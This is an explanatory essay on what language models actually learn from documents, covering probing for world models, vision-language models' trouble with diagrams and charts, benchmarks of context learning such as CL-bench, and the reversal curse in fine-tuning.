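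*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) used probes to look for a record of changing situations in two early language models, BART and T5. It tested them on two kinds of text. Alchemy texts describe beakers of coloured liquid and then give instructions to drain, pour or mix them. TextWorld texts come from a simple adventure game. If a chest holds only a key and the player takes the key, the chest is then empty, although this isn't written in the text.

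The Alchemy probe works as follows. Let v be the average of the model's vectors for the words that first describe a beaker. Let s be the model's vector for a possible fact, such as "the second beaker has 3 green". The probe learns a table of numbers W and gives each possible fact the score

s · (W v)

It then picks the fact with the highest score. Unlike most chatbots, BART and T5 process their input in both directions, so the vectors for the opening description can reflect what happens to the beaker later.

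These are the percentages of single items (beakers, or game objects and pairs of objects) and of whole situations that came out entirely right:

| | TextWorld: items | TextWorld: situations | Alchemy: items | Alchemy: situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, fine-tuned on these texts | 96.9 | 53.8 | 75.5 | 14.3 |
| T5, general pre-training only | 94.3 | 38.9 | 74.1 | 4.3 |
| Network with random weights | 74.5 | 11.3 | 64.9 | 0.4 |
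| Guess the most common outcome | 81.8 | 1.8 | 32.4 | 0 |
| Assume that nothing changed | 74.1 | 9.7 | 62.7 | 0 |

The probe did much better on T5 than on a network with random weights, so it was detecting something the model had learned, mostly from general pre-training. But the model's record of a whole situation was usually wrong in Alchemy and often wrong in TextWorld, although most people would find both very easy to follow.

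A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. To test that, researchers change the vectors and check whether the output changes to match. Li and colleagues wrote pairs of Alchemy texts that opened with the same description and then drained different beakers, for example beaker 1 in text A and beaker 2 in text B. They then replaced text A's vectors for beaker 2 with those from text B. No real text had produced this mixture, but if the vectors record what the beakers contain, it should represent both as empty. The instructions T5 generated next were consistent with two empty beakers 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% for text A's unaltered vectors and 29.1% for text B's. BART showed the same pattern with lower scores.

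This is good evidence that a language model can keep a partial record of a simple situation and use it when it writes. Such a record is a modest version of Kintsch's situation model. Li and colleagues stress that their situations contain only a handful of objects, and that they don't know whether the models' mistakes come from errors in the record. But *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) tested what models predict, without using probes, and suggested that the models either don't capture the situation or don't use it.

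### A board without a rulebook, and a broken map

The board game Othello provides a cleaner test. Players take turns placing discs, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it encloses in a line. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a small language model that saw only lists of moves, such as "A4", with no rules and no board. There are far too many possible games to memorise. Tracking the position of each disc would help the model predict legal moves, and probes indicated that it did track them. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that even a very simple probe could read the state of the board from the model, and later interventions suggested that the model uses this information.

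Researchers still disagree about how good this internal board is. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cites a 2024 analysis that found it fragmented, and warns that probes can make a model's representation of the world look sounder than it is. A probe can locate each disc without showing that the model treats the whole position consistently.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, tests for that kind of consistency. One example is a model that gives taxi directions. If two routes end at the same corner, the same onward routes are possible from both, so a model with a coherent map should accept the same continuations for each. If the routes end at different corners with different ways out, the model should distinguish between them. The taxi model gave good directions but did badly on these measures,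 and its directions became unreliable when there were detours. The measures only work where the world being modeled has a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, so they suit street grids and board games better than hospital laboratories.

A follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), trained a model on the orbits of planets and tested how it extrapolated from a small amount of new information. The model predicted the orbits accurately, but the forces it predicted on the planets fitted a nonsensical law instead of Newton's. The researchers also found that models with a better grasp of the underlying rules, as measured by the extrapolation test, did better when fine-tuned for new tasks that depend on those rules.

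That last finding matters for learning from text because a model without a coherent picture of how an analyser works can still answer the usual questions about it. Such a model is likely to struggle with a fault that the manual doesn't describe, which is the equivalent of a detour. But the taxi and orbit models were specialised, and general-purpose models are also trained on text about maps and gravity, so they may not fail in the same way.

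### Correct definitions, wrong applications

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, looked for similar gaps in general-purpose models, without examining their internal states. They argue that exams work on people because, in practice, people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule them all out. If models misunderstand concepts in ways that people never do, they can pass the same exam and still have the concept wrong. The paper calls this "potemkin understanding", after the Potemkin villages, which were supposedly just façades.

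In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they failed on average 40% of the time when they had to produce an example of it, and 40% when they had to edit one. They were wrong a little over a quarter of the time when judging whether something was an example. The reported failure rate for this task is 0.55 because it is doubled so that guessing scores 1.

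One objection is that defining a concept is a poor test of understanding even for people. Many students can recite a definition they can't use, just as Kintsch and Rawson's reader could repeat the sentences about heart valves without knowing how a heart works. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore also required models to classify several examples correctly before crediting them with the concept. Models that met this requirement did only modestly better on further examples.

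The tasks might also be too hard for people. The researchers reply with examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make, but these are less convincing than scores from people taking the same test. Some of the answers also depend on experts' judgement of whether a Reddit post shows a psychological bias.

In another experiment, the models produced an example or a non-example of a concept and then judged it in a separate session. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, but DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, did so only about 2% of the time. R1 still wasn't much better at applying concepts, and got 39% of the production tasks and 52% of the editing tasks wrong. Developers have since replaced most of these models, and newer ones may well do better. But the gap between explaining and applying a concept is a reason to test a model's grasp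 of page 80 with several unfamiliar faults, as well as asking it to explain the warning.

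## How well do models read charts, diagrams and images?

Much of the technician's manual consists of wiring diagrams, tables of error codes, calibration curves and drawings of parts, and some of what they show appears nowhere in the text. A language model can use them only if something first converts the images into input it can process.

### From page to tokens

A vision-language model is a language model with an extra component for images. *DeepSeek-OCR* (Wei, Sun and Li, 2025) describes one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The software scales the page to fit a fixed size, such as 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and cuts it into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, 4,096 in this case. An encoder, a neural network trained on images, turns each patch into a vector and combines information from nearby patches. A compressor then merges these into 256 vectors, and a second part of the encoder relates them to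 one another across the whole page. A final step, usually called projection, converts the vectors to the same form as those for text tokens, and the language model takes them as input.

Each of the 256 vectors represents a square of 64 by 64 pixels. On an A4 page, that square is almost 2 cm wide, and a letter 2 mm high is only about seven pixels tall. The remedy is to cut the page into tiles and encode each tile as well as the whole page, which takes about 800 tokens a page. For newspapers, this lowered DeepSeek-OCR's error (roughly the share of characters that would need correcting) from 0.65 to 0.12. For books, which have far less text on a page, it made almost no difference.

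The image encoder can also lose fine detail. The AllSpark team's *ResVision* (2026) tested Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a recent Alibaba model, on simple patterns. Those with eight light-dark cycles per token had only 45% of their strength left at the end of the encoder. The encoder also produced different vectors for the same shape depending on whether it fell inside one token's square of the image or across the edge between two.

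In most of these models, the encoder processes the image without using the question, so it can't encode page 140 in more detail when someone asks about a fuse.

### Text first, or text as a picture

The alternative is to convert the page to text with optical character recognition (OCR) and give the model only the text. Traditional OCR is a pipeline in which one program finds the blocks of text and another reads them. This works well for prose. In the comparison by Wei, Sun and Li, a pipeline called MinerU had an error of 0.07 on ordinary English text, but 0.17 on tables and 0.31 on formulas. The result would be even worse for a wiring diagram, because plain OCR keeps the labels and drops the lines that connect them.

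DeepSeek-OCR mainly tested whether feeding text to a model as a picture could save tokens. The researchers converted 100 English pages of 600 to 1,300 text tokens each into 64 or 100 image tokens per page, then had the model write out the text. It got about 97% right when the text had up to ten times as many tokens as the image. At almost twenty times, it got about 60% right, though that figure comes from only four pages. At ten to one, the technician's whole manual would fit into little more than 10,000 image tokens.

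However, a model can get words right by guessing them from the words around them. Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, tested this by corrupting words and sentences so that the text no longer made sense. DeepSeek-OCR's accuracy fell from about 90% to 20%, while traditional pipelines were much less affected. The model also failed completely at around 10,000 text tokens, although its method is meant to help with long texts. Guessing is the bigger concern for manuals, because the surrounding sentence doesn't reveal a part number or a reagent concentration, and a wrong one looks just as plausible as the right one.

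### Puzzles that children can do

In 2024, the leading models scored well on tests about charts and documents but often failed at very simple geometry. *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) tested four of them on questions such as whether two circles overlap, how often two lines cross, and how many single-coloured routes join two stations on a toy subway map. The models averaged 58% over seven tasks and 49% on the subway maps. When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted more than five interlocking circles, it almost always answered "five", probably because the Olympic logo was so common in its training data.

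*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie et al., 2026) compared newer models with people on 388 visual puzzles, including mazes, spotting differences and counting stacked blocks. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. On a 20-puzzle version, most models did worse than the average three-year-old, and Gemini was about 20 points behind six-year-olds. The comparison with children is rough because each age group had only 20 children and they all came from one school population.

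Newer models still fail at many visual tasks that people find easy. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) tests models on 2,876 questions, each of which three people had independently answered correctly. The researchers removed questions that a model could answer without the image, as well as those that models had already mastered. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65.6%, even though a model got credit if any one of three attempts was right. It scored 83.4% at telling similar things apart but only 27.5% at counting. Because the questions that models had mastered were removed, these scores don't show how often GPT-6 Astra fails at easy visual questions in general.

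### Tracing a wire

Suppose the analyser's reagent heater stays cold. The technician gives a model the page with the wiring diagram and asks what rating the replacement fuse should have. In the diagram, a line runs from the heater to fuse F3, crossing two other lines on the way. A table beside the diagram lists F3 as 2 amps.

The model can go wrong in at least four ways. First, the encoder might blur away the dots that mark connections, since a dot 1 mm wide is only three or four pixels across when the page is 1,024 pixels high. The language model can't then recover them from those tokens. Second, even if the dots survive, the model might leave a crossing on the wrong line and end up at F2. Third, it might follow the right line but treat a crossing without a dot as a connection because it hasn't learned the convention. Fourth, it might find F3 but read the wrong row of the table. The first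 two are failures of perception, while the other two concern knowledge and reasoning.

Chen and colleagues report a case of a model switching lines. In the puzzle, three tangled lines lead from a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to coloured bins. Gemini 3 Pro described each path in words, took a wrong turn at a crossing, and swapped the bins for the cup and the apple core. It scored 13.2% on the benchmark's "connect the lines" puzzles, compared with 89.5% for adults. Chen and colleagues attribute the errors to translating a continuous curve into verbal directions. This is a plausible interpretation of the errors, but they didn't test it directly.

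A wrong answer alone doesn't show where the error came from, so researchers vary the test.

One way to find out why a model misreads an image is to change the image and keep the question the same. When Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues moved overlapping circles apart, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy at counting them rose from 66% to 100%. The model could evidently count, so its earlier errors came from difficulty separating the overlapping shapes.

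Another approach is to probe the encoder, much as researchers probed language models for the contents of beakers. In two small open models, a simple probe could determine from the encoder's vectors whether two circles overlapped, or how often two lines crossed, at least 99.47% of the time. The vectors contained the information, but the language model failed to use it. *ResVision* reports the same gap for a 2026 model, using strips with 6 to 20 objects spread across ten tokens. A probe recovered every count, while the model was right at least 93% of the time with 6 or 8 objects, 27% with 10, and never with 12 or more. The comparison favors the probe, which was trained on similar strips and only had to choose among seven possible counts.

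The encoder could still lose fine detail despite this evidence, because a gap between two large circles is much coarser than a thin stripe. In the wiring diagram, the encoder might well lose the dot, while the language model is more likely to lose track of a line that the encoder has represented correctly.

A third method is to compare a model's scores with and without the images. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes a system that adds vision to the language model GLM-5.2. On questions about several images at once, the system scored 39.6% with the images and 37.8% without them, a difference of only 1.8 points. On questions about a single image, including the image added 24.4 points when the question was about the relative positions of objects, but only 4.1 when it was about locating an object.

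The most direct way to check the fuse answer would be to tell the model in words that the heater's wire ends at F3. If it then gives the right rating, it had misread the diagram. Bertsch and colleagues ran a similar check on long lists by printing each message's category next to it.

Letting a model zoom in helps, but an enlarged detail can be hard to place in the full image. On 50 BabyVision images, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next related an enlarged detail to the full scene 72% of the time when it also had the complete picture, and 40–58% of the time when it had the detail alone. A close-up of the crossing would show the dot clearly, but not which line came from the heater. Longer reasoning seems to help less. It raised one large Qwen model's BabyVision score from 19.5% to 22.2%.

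### Charts

Reading a chart requires both perception and reasoning, and CharXiv, the best-known test of scientific charts, is meant to measure them separately. *START* (2025) describes it as having 1,000 charts from research papers. Its descriptive questions are about titles, legends and axis values, and its reasoning questions are about the trend or conclusion. People score 92.1% on the descriptive questions and 80.5% on the reasoning ones, according to *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* (2026). In *ChartVerse* (2026), a fairly small model with 8 billion weights improved from 46.4% to 60.8% on the reasoning questions after training on computer-generated charts.

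Charts that professionals use at work are harder. *Chartography* (2026) sets 100 tasks written by experts, some on engineering design charts, and the best frontier model setup passed 45.0% of its attempts. The score is low partly because tasks were included only if they were difficult for frontier models. The paper traces the failures to trouble finding the right place on the chart and trouble with the field's conventions, which would include the meaning of an unlabelled symbol in a wiring diagram.

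### Learning from documents with pictures

Reading a fuse number off a diagram is still a long way from learning how the machine works. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CLBench-V*, test both with 3,443 tasks from 14 sources, sorted into three levels:

- **Finding evidence in the context.** The model plans routes on subway maps, searches detailed photographs, locates players in sports scenes and compares scientific figures.
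- **Applying new information.** It already has the method but needs values or facts from the material. For example, it calculates a company's return on equity from a long financial report. Other tasks use web pages, long documents and scientific papers that contradict themselves.
- **Learning new knowledge.** It has to pick up a rule, procedure or conclusion from the material. Some tasks come from the text-only CL-bench, with the tables turned into images, and the others ask for the findings of recent medical papers.

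These are the preliminary scores, in percent:

| Model | Overall | Finding evidence | Applying information | Learning knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-30B-A3B | 28.5 | 30.8 | 13.1 | 35.4 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 19.9 | 17.6 | 25.8 | 21.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 19.6 | 18.7 | 28.8 | 14.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 28.1 | 6.9 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 18.6 | 15.1 | 29.5 | 19.6 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | 18.5 | 18.0 | 22.4 | 16.6 |

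The ranking is less informative than it looks because InternVL's lead comes from two sources, the scientific figures and the medical papers, which together supply almost half of the tasks. On the subway maps with short questions, InternVL scored 6.8%, while Kimi-K2.6 scored 68.0%. InternVL scored zero on the financial reports because they exceeded its maximum context.

The last column is particularly hard to interpret. Medical papers make up 86% of that level, and the model receives each paper only up to the results section. It therefore has to predict much of what the researchers found, which is a different skill from learning what a document teaches. Working with the tables from CL-bench is closer to what the technician does with her manual. Four of the six models solved none of those 96 tasks, and the best, Qwen3.6-27B, solved nine. An answer counted only if it met every requirement.

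There are no human scores for comparison, and none of the six models is among the strongest now available. Qwen3.6-27B also judged the open-ended answers, including its own. When Wei and colleagues had five judges score two models' answers, the average score ranged from 15.6% to 21.2%.

They also inspected failures by hand and found six types. A model may miss the evidence, attach it to the wrong thing, misapply it, override it with prior assumptions, identify the facts but not the rule behind them, or answer in the wrong format. They work through three cases but don't report how often each type occurs.

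In the first example, the model has to find a number on a particular street sign, add it to 2011, and give China's economic growth for the resulting year. The right sign shows 14, which leads to 2025 and 5.4%. The model made a perception error, taking 102 from a neighbouring sign, but its reasoning from there was sound. It calculated 2113 and found no growth figure for that year. In the second example, the model found the right opinion-poll chart but reported 33% instead of 18% because it matched the wrong group of respondents to the wrong answer.

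In the third case, a scientific figure contradicts the paper's description of a procedure. The procedure removes noise from a graph, so the graph's connections should be different after that step. The model proposed moving the box for the noise-removal step but left the graph unchanged. It treated the error as a layout problem, and a sharper image would not have shown what the procedure does.

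## Can models use new knowledge from a document they have just been given?

If the technician asks a model how long cold reagent should stand before calibration, the model only has to find the sentence on page 80. Now suppose the manual explains how the analyser builds its error codes. The letter stands for the part that failed, the number shows how severe the fault is, and anyone who clears a code above 50 has to run a control sample before the next patient's. If the screen shows R62, a code that isn't in the manual, the model has to learn these rules and apply them to the new code to help her. Working out the rules from a page of past faults with no explanation would be harder still.

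Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the term "context learning" for the ability to acquire new knowledge from documents in the context and apply it to tasks. It is a demanding form of in-context learning, which is any change in a model's behaviour that comes from its context while its weights stay fixed.

### How in-context learning works

The standard demonstration uses only a few examples. A model given four complaints to a hospital, each labeled "urgent" or "routine", will usually label a fifth one sensibly.

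The best-understood mechanism behind this is a pair of attention steps that Anthropic researchers named an induction head. Say the manual mentions a "Velmar clamp", a made-up name. In an early layer, attention adds to the vector for "clamp" the information that the previous token was "Velmar". When "Velmar" appears again pages later, a query in a later layer matches tokens that followed "Velmar", and "clamp" becomes a more likely next token. The model needs no prior knowledge of the clamp. By matching similar tokens instead of identical ones, the same mechanism could give the fifth complaint the label of the most similar earlier complaint. In 2022, the researchers found that small models become much better at using earlier text at about the point in training when induction heads form. Researchers understand much less about how a model applies a stated rule, such as the one for R62.

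Examples can also teach a model less than they seem to. In 2022, Sewon Min and colleagues replaced the correct labels in such examples with random ones, and accuracy barely fell. The examples mostly showed the models what the input looked like and which labels to choose from, while the ability to sort the items came from pre-training. Later experiments showed that larger models can follow labels that contradict what they already know, so they can learn from examples which label goes with which input. But it's hard to tell how much a model has learned from its context when the task is familiar, so researchers turned to unfamiliar tasks.

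### One grammar book

Kalamang is a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gave language models a grammar book several hundred pages long, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences, and asked them to translate. They scored each translation out of 100 by how many short runs of letters it shared with a reference translation. The best model, Claude 2, scored 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. A person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. The following year, Google reported that Gemini 1.5, whose context could hold the whole book, translated into Kalamang about as well as the person.

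This looked like a model studying an explanation of a language and then using it. Seth Aycock and colleagues tested that interpretation by separating the book's example sentences from its grammatical explanations, and found that almost all of the improvement came from the examples. Training a small conventional translation model on the same sentences worked about as well as giving a large model the book. A summary of the language's grammatical features did help models with two other tasks, judging whether a sentence was well formed and labeling the parts of words.

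So the models could translate Kalamang mostly by matching new sentences to old ones, and the test is little evidence either way about whether a model can learn from an explanation. Grammar books are written for linguists, and a person might also rely on the examples when translating. But page 80 of the technician's manual has an explanation and no worked example, and the same would be true of many contracts and safety rules. Testing whether models can learn from texts like these requires tasks they can't solve by copying an example.

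### CL-bench

Dou and colleagues built CL-bench for this purpose. Experts wrote 500 contexts with 1,899 tasks and 31,607 grading criteria, spending about 20 hours on each context and its tasks. To keep models from relying on what they already knew, the experts invented material, altered real material or chose obscure and very recent material. They might make up the legal system of a fictional country, for example, or change a scientific definition. The tasks fall into four categories:

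- **Domain knowledge reasoning.** The model decides a case under the fictional country's laws, or analyses an invented financial product.
- **Rule system application.** It plays a new game or writes code in a new programming language.
- **Procedural task execution.** It follows a product manual or a workflow, which is closest to the technician's situation.
- **Empirical discovery and simulation.** It finds patterns or laws in data, or reasons inside a simulated environment.

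One procedural task gives the model the documentation for a fleet of delivery drones. A user wants drone D-998 to make an urgent delivery of hazardous goods to Sector 4 in gusting wind, and tells the model to call a function that skips the safety checks. The documentation contains no such function, and it requires a request for airspace before any flight. Gemini 3 Pro refused to use the invented function, but the safe procedure it offered left out the airspace request and didn't fill in the drone's number or the destination. The response met two of the four criteria and got no credit.

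The ten models tested solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. These are the results for five of them, in percent:

| Model | Domain knowledge | Rule systems | Procedures | Discovery and simulation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 25.3 | 23.7 | 23.8 | 18.1 | 23.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23.7 | 19.0 | 22.6 | 15.1 | 21.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.6 | 17.2 | 21.4 | 11.7 | 18.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.5 | 17.7 | 16.4 | 10.1 | 15.8 |
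| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.6 | 13.8 | 14.2 | 8.0 | 13.2 |

*ContextGuard* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 solved only 0.9% of a sample of 1,000 tasks without the contexts. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high improved GPT-5.1's score slightly, from 21.2% to 23.7%. Scores fell as the contexts got longer, but length can't be the main problem, because most of the contexts are short. *Compile, Don't Memorize* (2026) gives a median of about 20,000 characters, or roughly eight pages of the technician's manual.

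The models solved 11.8% of the discovery and simulation tasks on average, and Dou and colleagues conclude that discovering laws in data is harder for them than applying stated rules. That conclusion is less certain when the category is broken down. On tasks with experimental data, GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 26.9%, both higher than their scores on the whole benchmark. The low scores came from observational data, where GPT-5.1 solved 16.8%, and from simulated environments, where most models scored below 11%. Contexts in this category are also longer than average. The strongest models may therefore be fairly good at finding a law in tidy experimental results but poor at the other tasks in the category.

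How a document presents its knowledge also made a large difference. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks that required locating and applying explicit legal provisions, and GPT-5.1 solved over 40%. The models did much worse at legal advice, where they had to weigh evidence and decide which principles applied. The R62 rule is like an explicit legal provision, while tracing high glucose results to cold reagent takes judgement similar to that needed for legal advice.

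### What a score of 23.7% means

A model solves a task only if its answer meets every criterion, a rule that Epoch AI's *CL-bench* also describes. The average task has 16.6 criteria. If a model had a 92% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, its chance of meeting them all would be

0.92^16.6 ≈ 0.25

On this arithmetic, a headline score of about 24% could come from a model that gets 92% of the details right.

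GPT-5.1 does worse than that. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that, at medium effort, it met 76.0% of the individual criteria and solved 22.6% of the tasks. If its misses had been spread at random, it would have had only about a 1% chance of meeting every criterion in a task with the average 16.6. Some tasks are easier to pass because they have fewer criteria, but GPT-5.1's misses must also be concentrated in some tasks, leaving others entirely right.

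Most of the failures do not appear to be near-misses, although Zhong and colleagues describe them that way. GPT-5.1 missed exactly one criterion in 281 tasks, about a fifth of its failures, and failed answers missed about five criteria on average. The strict scoring rule understates the quality of the typical answer, but forgiving one miss per task would raise GPT-5.1's score only to around 37%, which would still leave most tasks unsolved.

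Whether strict scoring is fair depends on the criterion. A flight plan without the airspace request is illegal however good the rest is, while an answer in the wrong tone is usually still of some use. Strict scoring also makes the test without contexts less convincing. A model could meet many of the criteria from general knowledge and still solve almost no tasks, so the 0.9% shows that nearly every task needs its context for something, but not how much of each task depends on it. Dou and colleagues didn't test people, so although a careful human reader would surely miss some of 16 criteria too, nobody knows how many. The experts who wrote the contexts already knew the answers, and novices might lack the background to take part.

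### A model as the judge

GPT-5.1 graded all the answers, including its own. Its verdicts agreed with those of Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen-3-Max more than 90% of the time, and people who checked 100 of its gradings also found more than 90% accurate. But most answers fail, so a judge that rejected everything would agree with the official verdict on about 83% of tasks, which makes these rates less impressive than they sound.

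*CL-bench Life* (2026), a separate test by the same institutions, gives a fairer measure. Its 405 tasks use everyday material such as group chats, personal notes and fitness logs. Pairs of judges agreed on 93–94.5% of verdicts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71–0.77, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Together, these figures imply that about 14% of the answers passed, which matches the share of tasks that models solved. They also imply that two equally strict judges would each reject roughly a fifth to a quarter of the answers that the other passed. Errors in both directions partly cancel out in a model's average, so the overall results are probably right, but a difference of a point or two between models means little.

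### Noticing a rule and using it

Dou and colleagues sorted the failures by type, and one answer could count under several types. GPT-5.1 ignored relevant context in 55.3% of its failed answers, misused context in 61.5%, broke a formatting rule in 35.3% and refused the task in 1.4%. Weaker models ignored relevant context more often, in up to 66.3% of their failed answers, but the share that misused context was between 60% and 66% for all ten models. Better models apparently pick up more of a document but are not much better at using what they pick up.

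In Zhong and colleagues' classification, 55.4% of the criteria check whether the answer follows rules set by the document, such as a required order, a prescribed label or the handling of an exception, and 22.6% check its facts. The rest were ambiguous. In one example, a model has to record anomalies in a stream of events, and the documentation specifies the exact warning for a missing event number. A model that notices the gap but omits the warning fails. Most of these rules are not hinted at in the user's question, but 95.5% of them can be traced to the context.

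GPT-5.1 handled these local rules about as well as it handled facts, meeting 76.7% of the criteria about rules and 73.4% of those about facts. The researchers conclude that the rules are a key bottleneck, but the rules account for more failures largely because more of the criteria are about them. A reader still has to learn them. For example, the technician wouldn't think to mention the rule about the control sample after a code above 50 when she asks about R62.

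To help the model with such rules, Zhong and colleagues had it list the document's requirements before answering, then check its draft against the list and correct it. This raised GPT-5.1's score from 22.6% to 28.1%. The list alone raised it to 26.1%, while a list taken from another task lowered it to 19.8%. Twelve other methods, several of which search the context for relevant passages, did no better than giving the model the full context.

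GPT-5.1's own list of requirements at least partly covered 83% of the criteria it still missed. Mancoridis and colleagues found a similar gap in models that defined a concept correctly but then failed to apply it. For these tasks, at least, applying a rule seems to be harder than stating it.

### Turning a document into skills

Si, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Context to Skills*, have the model practise on a document before it faces the real tasks. Their method, Ctx2Skill, produces a file of "skills", which are short written rules and procedures drawn from the context. It works in rounds:

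1. One copy of the model, the challenger, writes five practice tasks about the document, with grading criteria.
2. Another copy, the reasoner, attempts them with the document and the current skills file.
3. A judge marks each task as solved or failed.
4. Further copies study the failures, work out what the reasoner had missed and rewrite its skills file. They also study the solved tasks and rewrite the challenger's instructions, so that the next round is harder.

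After several rounds the practice tasks tend to become extreme, and the skills become too specialised to help with ordinary ones. The method therefore sets aside one hard task and one easy task from each round where it can. At the end it retests every version of the file on both sets and keeps the version with the highest

(share of hard tasks solved) × (share of easy tasks solved)

Multiplying the two scores penalises a file that does well on one set and badly on the other. The chosen file then goes into the context along with the original document.

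These are the CL-bench scores, in percent:

| Model | No skills | Skills written in one pass | Ctx2Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.1 | 12.3 | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 21.1 | 22.1 | 25.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.2 | 19.1 | 21.4 |

Asking the model to summarise the document as skills in one pass barely helped, so most of the gain comes from the practice. One round of practice was nearly enough. GPT-4.1 scored 15.9% with the file from the first round and only 14.7% with the file from the fifth. The quality of the file also depends on which model wrote it. Skills written by GPT-5.1 raised GPT-4.1's score to 16.1%, almost as high as GPT-4.1's own skills did, but skills written by GPT-4.1 raised GPT-5.1's score to only 23.1%.

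These gains should be discounted somewhat because GPT-5.1 judged both the practice tasks and the final answers, so the skills may partly reflect what GPT-5.1 scores highly. The method also takes a lot of computation per task when each document serves only one. *Ask Before You Answer* (Qi, Hu and colleagues, 2026) ran it on *CL-bench Life*, where almost every task has its own context, and the method used 2.4 to 3.1 million tokens per task. A laboratory that consults the same manual every day could spread that computation over many questions. Whether such a saved file lets a model improve over a series of tasks is a separate question about memory systems.

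### Newer models

Few scores are available for models released in 2026, and they don't show a large improvement. Si and colleagues report 19.2% for Kimi K2.5, and Zhong and colleagues report 14.1% for Qwen3.5-27B. *Cl Bench* (2026), a leaderboard on the website AnotherWrapper, ranked Tencent's Hy3 first at 23.8% on 1 December, with MiniMax M3 at 20.5%. It lists only three models, and Tencent helped create the benchmark, so this is weak evidence about the state of the art.

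GPT-5.4 scored highest on *CL-bench Life*, with 19.3%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 17.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 16.9%. These scores aren't comparable with those on CL-bench. On about 77% of the tasks, GPT-5.4 met at least 60% of the criteria. These comparisons and the one on CLBench-V, Wei and colleagues' test with images, don't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, either of which might do considerably better.

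In the most recent test, in October, Qi and colleagues ran Kimi K3, Grok 4.7, GLM-5 and GPT-6-Luna on *CL-bench Life*. The four models solved 14.6% of the tasks on average. In one task, a user pasted in fifty chess games and mentioned being uncomfortable with chess notation. Two messages later, the user asked which moves would have been better, and all four models answered in notation. The models met 81% of the grading criteria whose wording mostly appeared in the final request, but only 67% of the others.

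Qi and colleagues then had each model turn the request into a checklist and a set of questions about the context, answer using them, and check the result against quotations from the context. The average rose to 21.0%. On GPT-6-Luna, though, most of the improvement came from giving the model the same instructions for every task, such as to read all the relevant parts, include every item that qualifies and keep to the user's format. These instructions added 3.8 points to the share of criteria it met, compared with 1.6 for the questions specific to the request. Some apparent failures to learn from a document may therefore be due to a lack of thoroughness.

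## Why does training on a text not teach a model as reading teaches a person?

A model loses what it learns from a document in its context when the session ends. The obvious remedy, training the model on the document, works much less well than one might expect. The aim is to store the knowledge in the weights, so that the technician's laboratory, for example, could fine-tune a model on the manual and ask it about high glucose results a month later without supplying any of the text.

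### One step of training

Take the sentence "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", about a composer who doesn't exist. If each name counts as a single token, the penalty that training tries to reduce is

L = −log P(is | Uriah Hawthorne) − log P(the | Uriah Hawthorne is) − … − log P(Abyssal Melodies | Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of)

Training then adjusts each weight w slightly to lower L:

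w(new) = w − η × (slope of L with respect to w)

Here η is the learning rate, a small number such as 0.00002. Every term in L is the probability of one token given the tokens before it, so the step makes these words more likely in this order. It usually makes similar sentences somewhat more likely too, because they depend on many of the same weights. But no term in L depends on what the sentence implies.

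Reading works in almost the opposite way to training. In Kintsch's account, readers forget a text's exact wording first and keep a lasting memory of the situation it describes.

### The reversal curse

L also has no term for P(Uriah Hawthorne | The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is). Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, showed what happens without one. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts about invented celebrities, writing each fact in 30 different ways. For some celebrities the name always came before the description, and for others it always came after. They then asked new questions in both directions. In a separate test, they put the sentence in the context of a GPT-3 model without fine-tuning, along with three worked examples. These are the percentages of right answers for the largest model:

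| Order in the sentence | Same order | Reverse order | Reverse order, sentence in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 | 100 |

After training on names followed by descriptions, the model gave the right name no more probability than a random one when prompted with a description. Larger models did no better, and neither did models also trained on facts about other celebrities in both orders, which might have taught them that such facts are reversible.

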